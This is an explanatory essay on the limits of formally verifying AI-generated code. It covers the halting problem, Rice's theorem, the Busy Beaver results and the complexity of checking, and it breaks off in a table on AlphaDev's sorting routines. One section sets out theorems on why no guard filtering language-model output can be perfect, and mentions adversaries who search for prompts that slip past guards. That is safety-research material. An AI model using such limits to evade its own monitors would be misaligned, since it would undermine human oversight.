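# Formal verification of AI-generated code: what can be checked exhaustively and what is undecidable

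## Why no checker can decide every program

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually largely automated, to establish that a program meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Engineers developed its methods for code that people wrote. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write programs too, often faster than anyone can read them, so the old question of whether a machine could check any program for correctness matters more. No machine can do this for every program, and the proof is short. However, the impossibility holds only under exact conditions, and many useful checks fall outside them.

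Suppose someone asks a language model for a script that compresses old log files, and wants a guarantee before running it that it never deletes a file. Testing the script on a few directories shows only what it does in those, while a guarantee has to cover every possible directory, including those with unusual file names that nobody thought to test.

In the theorems below, a *program* is a text in a Turing-complete language, one that can express every computation any computer program can, given unlimited memory. Python and most other general-purpose languages are Turing-complete. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, such as "never deletes a file" or "returns the input list in ascending order". Both examples describe a *semantic property*, a property of what a program does when run rather than of its text. "Does not contain the word `delete`" is a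 property of the text, and a simple search can check it. That search doesn't show whether the program deletes files, because a program can assemble a delete command from fragments at run time, and a harmless program can have the word in a comment.

A *checker* is an algorithm that accepts or rejects a program with respect to a specification. Ideally, it is *sound*, meaning it never accepts a program that violates the specification, and *complete*, meaning it never rejects one that meets it, and it always stops with an answer. Any two of these are easy to achieve. A checker that rejects everything is sound and always stops, one that accepts everything is complete and always stops, and one that runs forever on every program is sound and complete because it never accepts or rejects anything. Achieving all three at once is hard. If some algorithm does so for a given property of programs, that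 property is *decidable*.

### The halting problem

The simplest thing to ask about a program is whether it ever stops. Suppose that a checker `halts(p, x)` existed which always worked out correctly whether program p stops when started on input x. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual argument against it, which uses the checker as a part of one awkward program q:

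```
q(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

A program is text, so q can take a program as input, just as a compiler does. This means we can run q on its own text. If `halts(q, q)` returns true, q enters its infinite loop, so the checker was wrong. If it returns false, q stops at once, so the checker was wrong again. The checker has no other answer to give, so it cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works internally, so a more sophisticated version would fail too.

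In a letter to *The Computer Journal*, Strachey (1965) made the same argument with a three-line routine. Alan Turing had given him a proof in a railway carriage on the way to a conference in 1953, but Strachey promptly forgot the details and came to suspect that the proof must be long or complicated.

Hamkins and Nenu found no halting problem in Turing's 1936 paper, *On Computable Numbers*, which textbooks usually credit with proving it undecidable. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he created the framework and proved an equivalent result, that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol. This result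 is closer to the log-file script than the halting problem is, because replacing "prints a given symbol" with "deletes a file" gives the question about the script.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that the undecidability of halting and printing extends to every semantic property that at least one program has and at least one lacks. Rice worked with programs that list sets of numbers, and he put the result more strongly, saying that no general method can extract any information about a set from the program that lists it.

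The proof shows that a checker for the property would also settle halting. For "never deletes a file" it goes as follows. Pick any program p and any input x, and write a new program W around them:

```
W(input):
    simulate p on x, touching no files
    delete report.txt
```

W's first line simulates p on x in memory, as an emulator does, without carrying out any of p's file operations, so nothing in p can count as a deletion by W. If p stops on x, the simulation ends and W's second line deletes the file. If p runs forever on x, so does the simulation, and W never deletes anything. W therefore violates the specification exactly when p stops on x.

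Suppose a checker for "never deletes a file" were sound and complete and always stopped. For any p and x, we could write W and give it to the checker without ever running it. The checker would reject W if p halts on x and accept it otherwise. This would give us a working `halts`, which cannot exist, so the checker cannot exist either.

The same argument works for specifications that don't involve files. If a program that does nothing complies with the specification, W's second line can be any program known to violate it. If doing nothing violates the specification, as with "prints a receipt", the second line is instead a program known to comply, and W complies exactly when p stops. These two cases cover every semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

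Rice classified programs by the results they produce. This misses some file deletions, because a program can delete a file and then run forever without returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) restates the theorem for traces. A trace is the sequence of actions a program performs, whether or not it ever finishes. The proof just given also works here because W performs no action during the simulation.

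The theorem covers most of the properties verification engineers care about. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) lists memory safety, the equivalence of two programs, and unreachability (whether a program can never reach a given point) as undecidable for this reason. Valmari (2013) gives a more everyday example in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, noting that it may be impossible to find out whether some weird-looking program is a correct syntax checker for C++.

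Restricting a language to programs that always stop does not remove the problem, which Rice addressed in the same paper. The log-file example shows why. Suppose W instead takes a number n as its input, simulates p for only n steps, and deletes the file if p has stopped by then. This W stops on every input, but deciding whether *some* n leads to a deletion is equivalent to deciding whether p halts. The difficulty now comes from the infinite number of possible inputs instead of infinite running time. Rice noted that the problem remains even for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly what programs can compute when every loop has its number of repetitions fixed before it starts.

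### Finding violations and certifying their absence

Whether a script never deletes a file is undecidable, but a machine can eventually confirm any violation, even though it cannot confirm compliance in every case. It runs the script on the first possible input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. If any input leads to a deletion, this procedure finds it in finite time. Running the procedure on all programs in parallel produces an endless list that eventually includes every program that can delete a file.

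No procedure can list exactly the safe programs, as one can for the unsafe ones. If such a procedure existed, a machine could produce both lists in parallel until a given program appeared on one of them. Every program is either safe or unsafe, so it would eventually appear, and the machine would have decided an undecidable property. A search for violations can therefore prove a program unsafe by finding a deletion, but however long it runs without finding one, it does not prove the program safe. For some properties, such as "stops on every input", no procedure can list exactly the programs that have the property, or exactly those that lack it.

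*Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) shows what this means for property-based testing, in which a generator supplies random inputs to the software under test. For any non-trivial semantic property, no generator can cover either all the programs that have it or all the programs that lack it. This limits compiler testing, because a compiler's inputs are programs. For example, a tester who wants to cover a compiler's behaviour on all non-terminating programs cannot generate them all.

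Amer and colleagues show that a language model that emits only safe programs must miss infinitely many safe programs. Trying all prompts and all random seeds in turn lists everything a given model can emit. If the model emitted only safe programs and missed just finitely many, adding those to its output would give a list of all safe programs, which no procedure can produce. Such a model would still make checking its programs for safety unnecessary, and the limitation may be acceptable if the programs it can emit are enough for the work.

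### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem concerns a single algorithm that has to handle every program, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a given program correct. Rice himself wrote, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Turing makes a similar point in a footnote about the machines in his paper, noting that no general process exists but that one can often settle the matter for certain classes of them.

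In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) describe how their theorem-proving program proved that no program solves the halting problem, stated for the language Pure LISP, after they suggested definitions and intermediate lemmas. A machine can prove this limit on machines without paradox because the theorem is a single statement with a finite proof.

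Valmari makes the difference between "every program" and "this program" exact. Suppose a halting tester may answer "I don't know" but is otherwise always right. By the halting argument, there is some case on which it gives no verdict. Adding the correct answer for that case as an exception produces a new tester, which fails on another case by the same argument. This process can be repeated without end, so every such tester fails on infinitely many cases, but for each case there is some tester that answers correctly.

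A checker that guards a server has to reject any program it can't decide. Its users then get soundness and an answer every time, but the checker also makes *false rejections*, turning away programs that meet the specification. The number of false rejections depends on how much computation the checker does. Valmari describes an extreme case, a tester that simulates the program for up to 9^(9^n) steps, where n is the combined length of program and input. It answers "yes" if the program stops within that limit and "no" if the program returns to a configuration it has already been in, since it will then loop forever. Otherwise, it gives up. For n = 2 the limit is already about 2 × 10^77 steps, so nobody will ever run this tester, but it shows how far the undecided cases can in principle be reduced.

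Results about a checker's average error rate depend heavily on details of the programming language. For one model of Turing machines, *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* gives a fast procedure that can decide whether a program halts for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs grow. The procedure works because in almost all of these random programs the machine's head soon runs off the left edge of its tape. About 13.5% of the programs (1/e² in the limit) contain no instruction that leads to the halt state.

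Valmari calls this "an anomaly stealing the result" and illustrates it with an invented language, SpaciousC++, which is C++ except that a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. SpaciousC++ can compute anything that C++ can, yet a tester that always answers "halts" is right about almost all its programs. Building on earlier work by Nancy Lynch, Valmari also shows the opposite for languages where a program can carry a block of raw data packed at full density: any given tester fails on some fixed positive share of all programs once the programs are long enough. Neither result carries over to code that a language model writes at someone's request, because such code is nothing like a random sample of all possible texts, so a tester's error rate on it has to be measured.

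### Perfect filters for language-model output

Amer and colleagues studied when it helps that a filter receives only the output of one language model, rather than arbitrary programs. A *generator* takes a prompt and a random seed and emits a string. A *policy* is a set of forbidden strings. A *guard* takes the prompt and the output and either blocks the output or passes it. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output and *complete* (their term is "permissive") if it passes every permitted one. They proved that, for a generator able to emit every finite string, a sound and complete guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable.

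If an algorithm decides which strings the policy forbids, a guard can run it and block those strings. Conversely, suppose that a perfect guard exists. To decide whether the policy forbids a string w, we first need a prompt that produces w, because the guard takes both a prompt and an output. We can find one by trying each pair of prompt and seed until the generator emits w. The search must end, because the generator can emit every string. We then run the guard on that prompt and w. Its verdict is correct by assumption, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

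When a policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, adding a finite list of corrections would produce a guard that decides the policy, which is impossible. If the guard is sound, all of its errors are false rejections. For example, "Block every program that deletes a file" is undecidable by Rice's theorem for traces, so a filter on the generator's output either lets some deleting programs through or blocks infinitely many harmless ones.

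The impossibility result assumes a generator that can emit every string, though it only needs one that can emit the programs W from the proof of Rice's theorem, for every p and x. A deployed model has a cap on the length of its output, so it has finitely many possible outputs, and an enormous table with the correct verdict for each would be a perfect guard. But no algorithm can produce the correct table for every cap. Such an algorithm would decide the policy, because any string could be classified by producing the table for its length and looking the string up. The theorem therefore rules out a general method for building perfect guards, but not the existence of a perfect guard for a particular capped model.

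A stronger model may well do better as the judge on average. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* reports that the best reasoning models come close to specialised tools at predicting whether programs terminate. But a language model, together with the procedure that samples its answers, is a program, and the theorem covers every guard that a computer can run, whatever its size or training.

Taking a majority vote over many sampled answers does not help either. Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, every randomized guard that always finishes has some output on which it is wrong with probability at least one half. Such a guard can make only finitely many different sequences of coin tosses on a given output, so another program could go through them all and compute the majority verdict exactly. If that verdict were always right, the program would decide the policy, which is impossible.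 Also, when a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can vet guards in advance by telling from their code whether they are sound.

The results above do not weight errors by how often they occur. For any fixed probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted members of that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Building such a guard requires knowing which members are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can determine that for every finite set. A low average error rate is also less reassuring when there are adversaries, because people who search for prompts whose outputs get past a guard are not drawing from the distribution used to measure its error.

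The operating system can enforce this specification without predicting deletions, by letting the script run and stopping it the moment it tries one. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor is exact if it observes every action of a running program and can stop each one, because it only has to recognise the next action. But the monitor acts only once the script is running, and a script stopped halfway can leave a server in an inconsistent state. The guarantee also covers only the actions on the monitor's list. If the harm lies in the contents of a file that the script writes and another machine later runs, a monitor that must judge those contents before delivery has to solve the undecidable problem again.

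### Three methods behind practical checkers

An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) takes a logical formula about things like integers, bit strings and arrays, and searches for values that make it true or shows that there are none. A checking tool can translate "some input makes this program violate the specification" into such a formula. Any values the solver finds are then a *counterexample*, a concrete input on which the specification fails. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the program passes.

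*Model checking* applies to systems with finitely many states. A state is the full contents of a program's memory and registers, plus its current position in the code. The checker examines every reachable state, one at a time or in large sets, and either confirms that none violates the specification or returns a run that leads to a violation.

*Abstract interpretation* analyzes a program using approximate values instead of exact ones. For example, it might record only that a variable is between 0 and 255. The method is sound because the approximation covers every possible run, but it can also include runs that can never happen, and a violation in one of those causes a false rejection.

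## Which limits make checking decidable

Rice's theorem applies to Turing-complete languages, so a checker that is sound, complete and always stops is possible only if programs are limited in some way. A language designer can limit the instructions, the length of a program, the number of steps it runs for, the memory it uses, or the inputs it accepts. A finite set of instructions is not enough on its own, because every programming language has one, including Turing-complete languages such as Python.

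### How few instructions are enough

Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two counters and two kinds of instruction is Turing-complete. Each counter holds a whole number, zero or greater, with no upper limit. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps elsewhere in the program if the counter is already zero. This program doubles a number:

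```
1: if A is 0, go to 4; otherwise subtract 1 from A and go to 2
2: add 1 to B and go to 3
3: add 1 to B and go to 1
4: stop
```

If A starts at 5 and B at 0, the machine stops with 0 in A and 10 in B. Similar programs multiply or divide by any fixed number, and a division program can end on different lines depending on whether there is a remainder.

Two counters can simulate many by using multiplication and division. Suppose a program needs four counters with values a, b, c and d. The machine stores them in counter A as the number 2^a × 3^b × 5^c × 7^d and uses counter B as scratch space. To add 1 to a, it doubles A. To subtract 1 from b, it divides A by 3. To test whether c is zero, it checks whether A is divisible by 5. Four counters are enough to simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One counter holds the cells to the left of the machine's head,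 read as a binary number, and another holds the cells to the right. Moving the head means doubling one of these numbers and halving the other, using the remaining two counters as scratch space. The two-counter simulation is extremely slow, and its input must be encoded in the same way, but it stops if and only if the Turing machine does.

One instruction is also enough. The usual example is *subleq* ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"), which subtracts the number in one memory cell from the number in another, stores the result in the second cell, and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or negative. Five cells are enough to imitate Minsky's machine, with two for the counters and three for the constants 1, −1 and 0. Subtracting −1 from a counter adds 1 to it, and subtracting 1 reduces it by 1. Subtracting 0 tests whether a counter is zero, because it leaves the counter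 unchanged and jumps only if it is zero. Subtracting the 0 cell from itself always gives zero, so the program always jumps. A checker that decided halting for all subleq programs would therefore decide it for all two-counter machines, and so for all Turing machines.

Both constructions depend on cells that can hold numbers of any size. If each of the five cells held only 32 bits, the memory could be in at most 2^160 states, and halting would be decidable even with the same instruction. Amer and colleagues point out more generally that restricting the format of programs does not restore decidability unless it limits what the programs can compute.

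Removing an instruction still helps when it makes an action impossible. If a language provides no way to delete a file, no program written in it can delete one, and no analysis is needed to confirm this. However, the remaining operations may combine to do the same damage.

### Limiting the length of a program

With 10 operations and 8 positions to fill, there are exactly 10^8 programs, and a computer can list them all in seconds. But to check a single program, we have to search over its runs, and limiting the program's length does not make its runs finite in number or duration. The doubling program above has four lines, but it has a different run for every starting value of A.

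The length limit does make the question decidable, because a table with the correct yes or no for each of the 10^8 programs is a decider, like the table of verdicts for a capped language model in the previous section. One of the 2^(10^8) possible tables is correct. The definition of "decidable" requires only that a correct algorithm exists, whether or not anyone can identify it.

Amer and colleagues prove that such a decider exists for any undecidable policy and any length bound. But as with the capped models, no algorithm can produce the decider from the bound.

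The missing information can fit in 27 bits, which is enough to store any number up to 10^8. Suppose we start each of the 10^8 programs on one fixed input and know only how many will stop, say 61,204,377. We can run all the programs in parallel, one step at a time, until that many have stopped. The others never will, so the correct count is enough to complete the table and build the whole decider. But no algorithm can compute the corresponding count for every length bound.

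The running time of the slowest program that stops would work equally well. Any program that runs longer than that will run forever. Mathematicians have spent six decades trying to find this number for very short programs.

### The Busy Beaver problem

In 1962 Tibor Radó defined the Busy Beaver game for Turing machines whose tape starts with a 0 in every cell. Each machine's program is a table that gives, for each state and each symbol under the head (0 or 1), the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine stops if it reaches an empty entry. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops. The game limits the program to n states and the input to a blank tape, but places no limit on steps or memory.

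By 1983 mathematicians had proved that the first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The next year Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how bbchallenge, an online collaboration whose contributors mostly had no academic affiliation, proved that it is.

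A five-state table has ten entries. Each entry can be empty or hold one of 20 instructions (two symbols, two directions, five next states), so there are 21^10 tables, or 16,679,880,978,201. The collaboration cut these down to 181,385,789 machines by filling in entries only when a run reached them. The enumeration starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches an empty entry, then branches into every way of filling that entry. If a partly filled machine runs forever without reaching an empty entry, its empty entries make no difference. For example, if the first entry is "write 0, move right, stay in this state", the machine moves right forever whatever the other nine entries contain, which rules out the need to check about 794 billion tables separately. The enumeration also keeps only one machine from each group that differs only in the names of the states.

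Each of the 181 million machines then needed a proof that it stops or that it doesn't. The machines that stop were easy, because simulating them for up to 47,176,870 steps takes little time. For the others, the contributors wrote what they called *deciders*, algorithms that each recognise some family of machines that never stop. Some deciders look for a pattern that repeats, possibly shifted along the tape. Almost all the rest use abstract interpretation. They replace the set of tape contents that the machine actually reaches with a larger set that is easier to describe, and then check three conditions:

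- The larger set includes the blank starting tape.
- One step of the machine from any member of the set leads to another member.
- No member of the set is one in which the machine stops.

If all three hold, the machine never leaves the set, so it never stops. The collaboration adapted one such technique from a program that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003, and it settled more than 99.87% of the machines that were not simple loops.

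No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually repeats a pattern of 8,468,569,863 steps, but only after more than 10^51 steps of apparent chaos. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

No reader could check 181 million cases. Even for four states, Brady had examined the last undecided machines from "voluminous printouts" and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none of them would stop. A contributor known as mxdys therefore wrote the whole argument in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a tool for writing formal proofs. Its *proof checker* confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules of the logic. The Coq proof first establishes that each decider is right whenever it gives an answer, then runs the enumeration and the deciders inside Coq. It has 27,274 lines, plus 10,553 that mainly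 cover the individual machines. Checking it originally took about 13 hours on a laptop and now takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

Anyone who trusts Coq needs only to read a 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms, and to accept one standard axiom, that two functions are equal if they agree on every argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly digest of the field, Marcelo Fornet used the language model Claude to translate the proof into Lean, another proof tool, in July 2026. He left out the machines Skelet #1 and Skelet #17, but their proofs followed within two weeks. The Lean translation makes it less likely that the result is due to a bug in Coq's proof checker.

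The decider from this work is easy to write. It runs a five-state machine for 47,176,870 steps and answers "never stops" if the machine is still running. The hard part was proving that every five-state machine that stops does so within that many steps.

The decider also applies only to machines that start on a blank tape. Blanchard and colleagues list as an open question whether some five-state machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program written on its tape. If one is, no algorithm can decide, for every starting tape, whether that machine stops. This is already true of some larger programs, such as a Python interpreter. The interpreter has a fixed length, but a checker that could decide, for every input, whether it stops would solve the halting problem for Python.

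### Why six states remain open

With six states, the enumeration grows to about 33 billion machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page counts 608 that remained undecided on 30 October 2026, down from 1,064 at the end of July, treating equivalent machines as one. If each machine is counted separately, the October figure is 1,303. According to the wiki, AI systems have contributed much more to this work than they did for five states. However, more effort may not be enough to decide the last few machines.

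One of them, Antihydra, starts with the number 8. If the number is even, Antihydra multiplies it by 3/2, and if it is odd, Antihydra multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. Repeating this gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra also keeps a score that starts at zero, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd number. It stops if the score falls below zero, which happens if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

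If the numbers were odd or even at random, the score would tend to rise, and Antihydra has already run so long that its estimated probability of ever halting is about 4.84 × 10^−224394395. Blanchard and colleagues call such machines "probviously" non-halting, from "probabilistic" and "obvious". But nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts, and its rule closely resembles the Collatz problem, a question about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades. Finding S(6) requires proving whether Antihydra and every machine like it halts.

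In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) found eleven more six-state machines that may belong in this group. Their system at Google DeepMind simulates a machine and compresses its tape into repeated blocks. The language model Gemini then proposes arithmetic rules that would produce those blocks, and the system proves in Lean that the machine follows the rules exactly. Whether each of the eleven machines stops is now an unanswered question about numbers. The paper calls its classification provisional, and it is for the Busy Beaver community to judge whether these questions are really hard.

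Even if someone found S(6), running six-state machines for that many steps would not be a practical way to decide whether they halt. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below it. Even 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of ten billion.

Larger machines encode well-known mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so it stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. Geek News Central's *The Unreadable Proof #1888* (2026) reports the mathematician Levent Alpöge's claim to have proved the hypothesis with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. If the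 proof holds up, that 744-state machine never stops. This would settle another program by a special method, but leave nearly all other 744-state machines undecided.

A 748-state Turing machine can search for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove this, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either. A lookup table that correctly says whether each 748-state machine halts does exist, but mathematicians would need stronger axioms than ZF to prove that a given table is correct.

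### Limiting the number of steps

A limit on steps is more useful than one on length. If a program stops within a million steps on a given input, a checker can simply run it and observe what it does. Amer and colleagues note that the limit need only be computable from the program's text. The specification can also contain the limit. For example, whether a program deletes a file *within its first million steps* is decidable in any language. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the answer depends on the program's speed as well as its actions.

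A fixed step limit makes checking decidable even when there are infinitely many possible inputs. A program that runs for at most a million steps, reading at most one symbol per step, can read at most a million symbols. The rest of the input can't affect the run, so the checker has only finitely many cases to cover. The number of cases can still be enormous, since a million binary symbols can take 2^1,000,000 values.

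The situation changes when the number of steps may grow with the input. In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied *loop programs*, in which variables hold natural numbers of any size. A loop program can set a variable to zero, copy one variable to another, add 1, and repeat a block. The number of repetitions is the value that some variable has when the loop starts, and nothing inside the loop can change it. Loop programs therefore always stop. The following example doubles X, and does so N times:

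```
loop N times:
    Y = X
    loop Y times:
        X = X + 1
```

The result is X × 2^N. If we put this code inside another loop that first copies X into N, and start with X = 1, then X becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and on the fourth pass a number with 620 digits. Since the program adds only 1 at a time, it would need at least that many steps. A guarantee that a program stops is therefore of little practical use if the program would run for longer than the computer lasts.

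The guarantee that every loop program stops also doesn't make it decidable whether two loop programs give the same result for every natural number. The previous section's script, which simulates n steps of a program p and deletes a file if p has stopped by then, can be written as a loop program because it needs only a loop that carries out one step of p on each repetition. Suppose it returns 1 instead of deleting the file, and 0 otherwise. It then returns 0 for every n exactly when p never stops, so a checker that could decide whether it is equivalent to a program that always returns 0 would solve the halting problem.

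Limiting n to values below 1,000 makes equivalence decidable again, since a thousand runs of each program settle it, however long those runs take.

### Limiting the memory

Every real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable in principle for the programs that run on it. Suppose that a program's entire state, including the registers and its position in the code, fits into b bits. There are then at most 2^b possible states. If the program receives no input while it runs, its current state completely determines the next one, so once a state recurs, the program will repeat the same steps forever. Any run of more than 2^b steps must repeat a state. A checker therefore only has to run the program for 2^b steps, and if the program hasn't stopped by then, it never will.

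A one-kilobyte memory has b = 8,192 bits and therefore 2^8192, or about 1.09 × 10^2466, possible states. A computer that had examined 10^18 states per second since the Big Bang would have examined roughly 4 × 10^35 by now. Halting is decidable for programs with a kilobyte of memory because the number of states is finite, but this method will never decide it for a program that uses more than a tiny fraction of them. A laptop has millions of times more memory, and each additional bit doubles the number of states.

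The number of states can grow just as fast when programs run side by side. Ten processes with 100 states each have 100^10 = 10^20 combined states, because each state of one process can occur together with every state of the others. Model-checking researchers call this *state explosion*.

The limit is very useful when memory is small. A controller for a set of traffic lights might need 20 bits, which gives 1,048,576 states, and a computer can visit all of them in about a second. Larger memories are sometimes manageable too. If a program copies a kilobyte of data without making decisions based on its contents, a checker can treat all 2^8192 possible contents as one case. For b bits of memory, 2^b is an upper bound on the number of states to check, and practical checkers depend on staying far below it.

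A memory limit can also make checking decidable when the input never ends. A web server may receive requests for years, and the number of possible request sequences is unlimited. But an earlier request can affect what the server does now only through the contents of its memory. The checker can represent the server as a graph of states, with an arrow from one state to another if some input leads from the first to the second. If the server has finitely many states and reads its input in pieces of limited size, the graph is finite. The specification fails exactly if a path of arrows leads from the starting state to a forbidden one. If the server also writes data to a disk or database and reads it back, that data is part of the state, and a model that omits it doesn't describe the real server.

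### Limiting the inputs, and the cost of combinations

Limiting the inputs does not by itself make checking decidable. The Busy Beaver problem is uncomputable even though every machine starts on the same blank tape. Limiting both the inputs and the number of steps leaves a finite number of possible runs to check. The simplest case is *loop-free* code on *fixed-width* numbers, in which every jump goes forward and every number has a set number of bits, such as 32. Each line runs at most once, so the program's length limits its steps.

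At a billion runs per second, a computer can try every value of one 32-bit input in about four seconds. Two such inputs have 2^64 pairs of values, which would take about 585 years to try. An SMT solver reasons about all the values at once and often gives an answer much sooner, but no known method is fast for every program.

Whether some input makes a loop-free program violate its specification is among the hardest questions in the class *NP*. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the input, and a single short run confirms it, assuming a computer can quickly recognise a violation once the run is over. The question is among the hardest in NP because any logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be turned into a loop-free program that reads n bits, evaluates the formula and deletes a file if the result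 is true. If the specification forbids deleting files, some input violates it exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to asking whether such a formula can be made true, so a fast method for checking loop-free programs would also give a fast method for every problem in NP.

A checker that certifies safety has to answer the opposite question, whether *no* input leads to a violation. This question is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest in *coNP*, the class of questions in which every "no" answer has a short proof. A failed check comes with a counterexample that anyone can run, but a successful check may have no short proof.

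If a program has loops and a finite memory of b bits, the shortest run that leads to a violation may pass through a large share of the 2^b states, so even a counterexample can be enormous. Checking a finite-state program from its text is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size and no such limit on running time.

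A moderate amount of memory is enough to check whether a program with b bits of memory can get from state s to state t in at most 2^b steps. Walter Savitch's method, published in 1970, tries every possible halfway state m. For each one, it checks whether the program can get from s to m in half the steps, then reuses the same memory to check whether it can get from m to t in the other half. It splits each of these checks in the same way, so after b rounds of halving only single steps remain. At any moment the checker stores about one b-bit state per round, which is about 8 megabytes in total for a program with one kilobyte of memory. The method would take even longer than visiting every state.

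The problem is also at least as hard as any other in PSPACE, because a program that solves a PSPACE problem in limited memory is a finite-state program. Checking whether that program ever reaches the line that outputs "yes" therefore solves the PSPACE problem.

These complexity figures apply when the checker receives a short program that describes a large number of states. If it receives a complete list of the states and the transitions between them, an ordinary graph search takes time proportional to the length of the list, but the hard part is then writing the list. The following table compares the combinations.

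| What is limited | Question | Decidable? | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Does the program stop? | No | Two counters, or one instruction, are already Turing-complete |
| Length, with one fixed input | Does the program stop? | Yes, for each length | No algorithm finds the decider for every length; Blanchard and colleagues proved one correct for five-state machines |
| Steps, to a number computable from the program's text, with one fixed input | Does the program perform a forbidden action? | Yes | One run, which may be very long |
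| Steps, to a finite but growing number (loop programs), with all natural numbers as inputs | Do two programs always give the same result? | No | Testing eventually finds any difference but cannot confirm that there is none |
| Steps and inputs (loop-free code on fixed-width numbers) | Do all inputs meet the specification? | Yes | coNP-complete |
| Memory, to b bits, with a short program describing the states | Can any sequence of inputs lead to a forbidden state? | Yes | PSPACE-complete, with up to 2^b states |
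| Memory, with a full list of states and arrows | Can any sequence of inputs lead to a forbidden state? | Yes | Time proportional to the length of the list |

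## Short instruction sequences: sorting routines and compiler rewrites

Compilers and standard libraries contain many short instruction sequences that run so often that removing one instruction can justify a long search for a better version. AI systems now do some of this searching. When the code is loop-free and works on fixed-width numbers, a checker can cover every input, either by running the code on a well-chosen list of inputs or by using an SMT solver.

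### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Sorting functions in standard libraries divide a long list into smaller and smaller pieces, then call a short routine written for exactly three, four or five items. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, found new versions of these routines. Unlike chatbot-style language models, AlphaDev treats programming as a single-player game and extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

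Each move added one instruction to the end of the routine. AlphaDev could use only a small part of the x86 instruction set. It could copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a particular result, such as "less than". Routines for lists of varying length could also use jump instructions. After each move, the game ran the unfinished routine on a fixed set of test lists. A neural network guided the search for the next move, using the code so far and the contents of the registers and memory for the test lists. The reward depended on how many outputs were correct and on how short or fast the routine was. AlphaDev explored at most 12 million programs for any sorting task.

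The following is one of its routines for three numbers a, b and c, rewritten in plain notation. P, Q, R and S are registers.

```
 1  P = b
 2  Q = c
 3  R = c
 4  compare R with P
 5  if R was at least P:  Q = P    (Q: smaller of b and c)
 6  if R was less:        R = P    (R: larger of b and c)
 7  P = R
 8  S = a
 9  compare P with S
10  if P was at least S:  P = S    (P: smaller of a and R)
11  if P was less:        R = S    (R: largest of all three)
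12  third place = R
13  compare S with Q
14  if S was at most Q:   P = Q    (P: middle value)
15  if S was greater:     S = Q    (S: smallest value)
16  second place = P
17  first place = S
```

The best earlier routine had 18 instructions and used a *sorting network*, a fixed series of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are in the wrong order. A swap needs an extra copy because the first assignment would otherwise overwrite a value that the second needs. At line 13, a sorting network would compare P with Q and swap them if necessary. AlphaDev's routine instead compares Q with S, which still holds a, so it needs one fewer copy. The smallest value is the same either way, because P differs from a only when a is the largest of the three.

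The table gives the instruction counts from Mankowitz and colleagues, together with the number of orderings that a test has to cover.

| Routine | AlphaDev | Earlier best | Orderings to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 | 13 |
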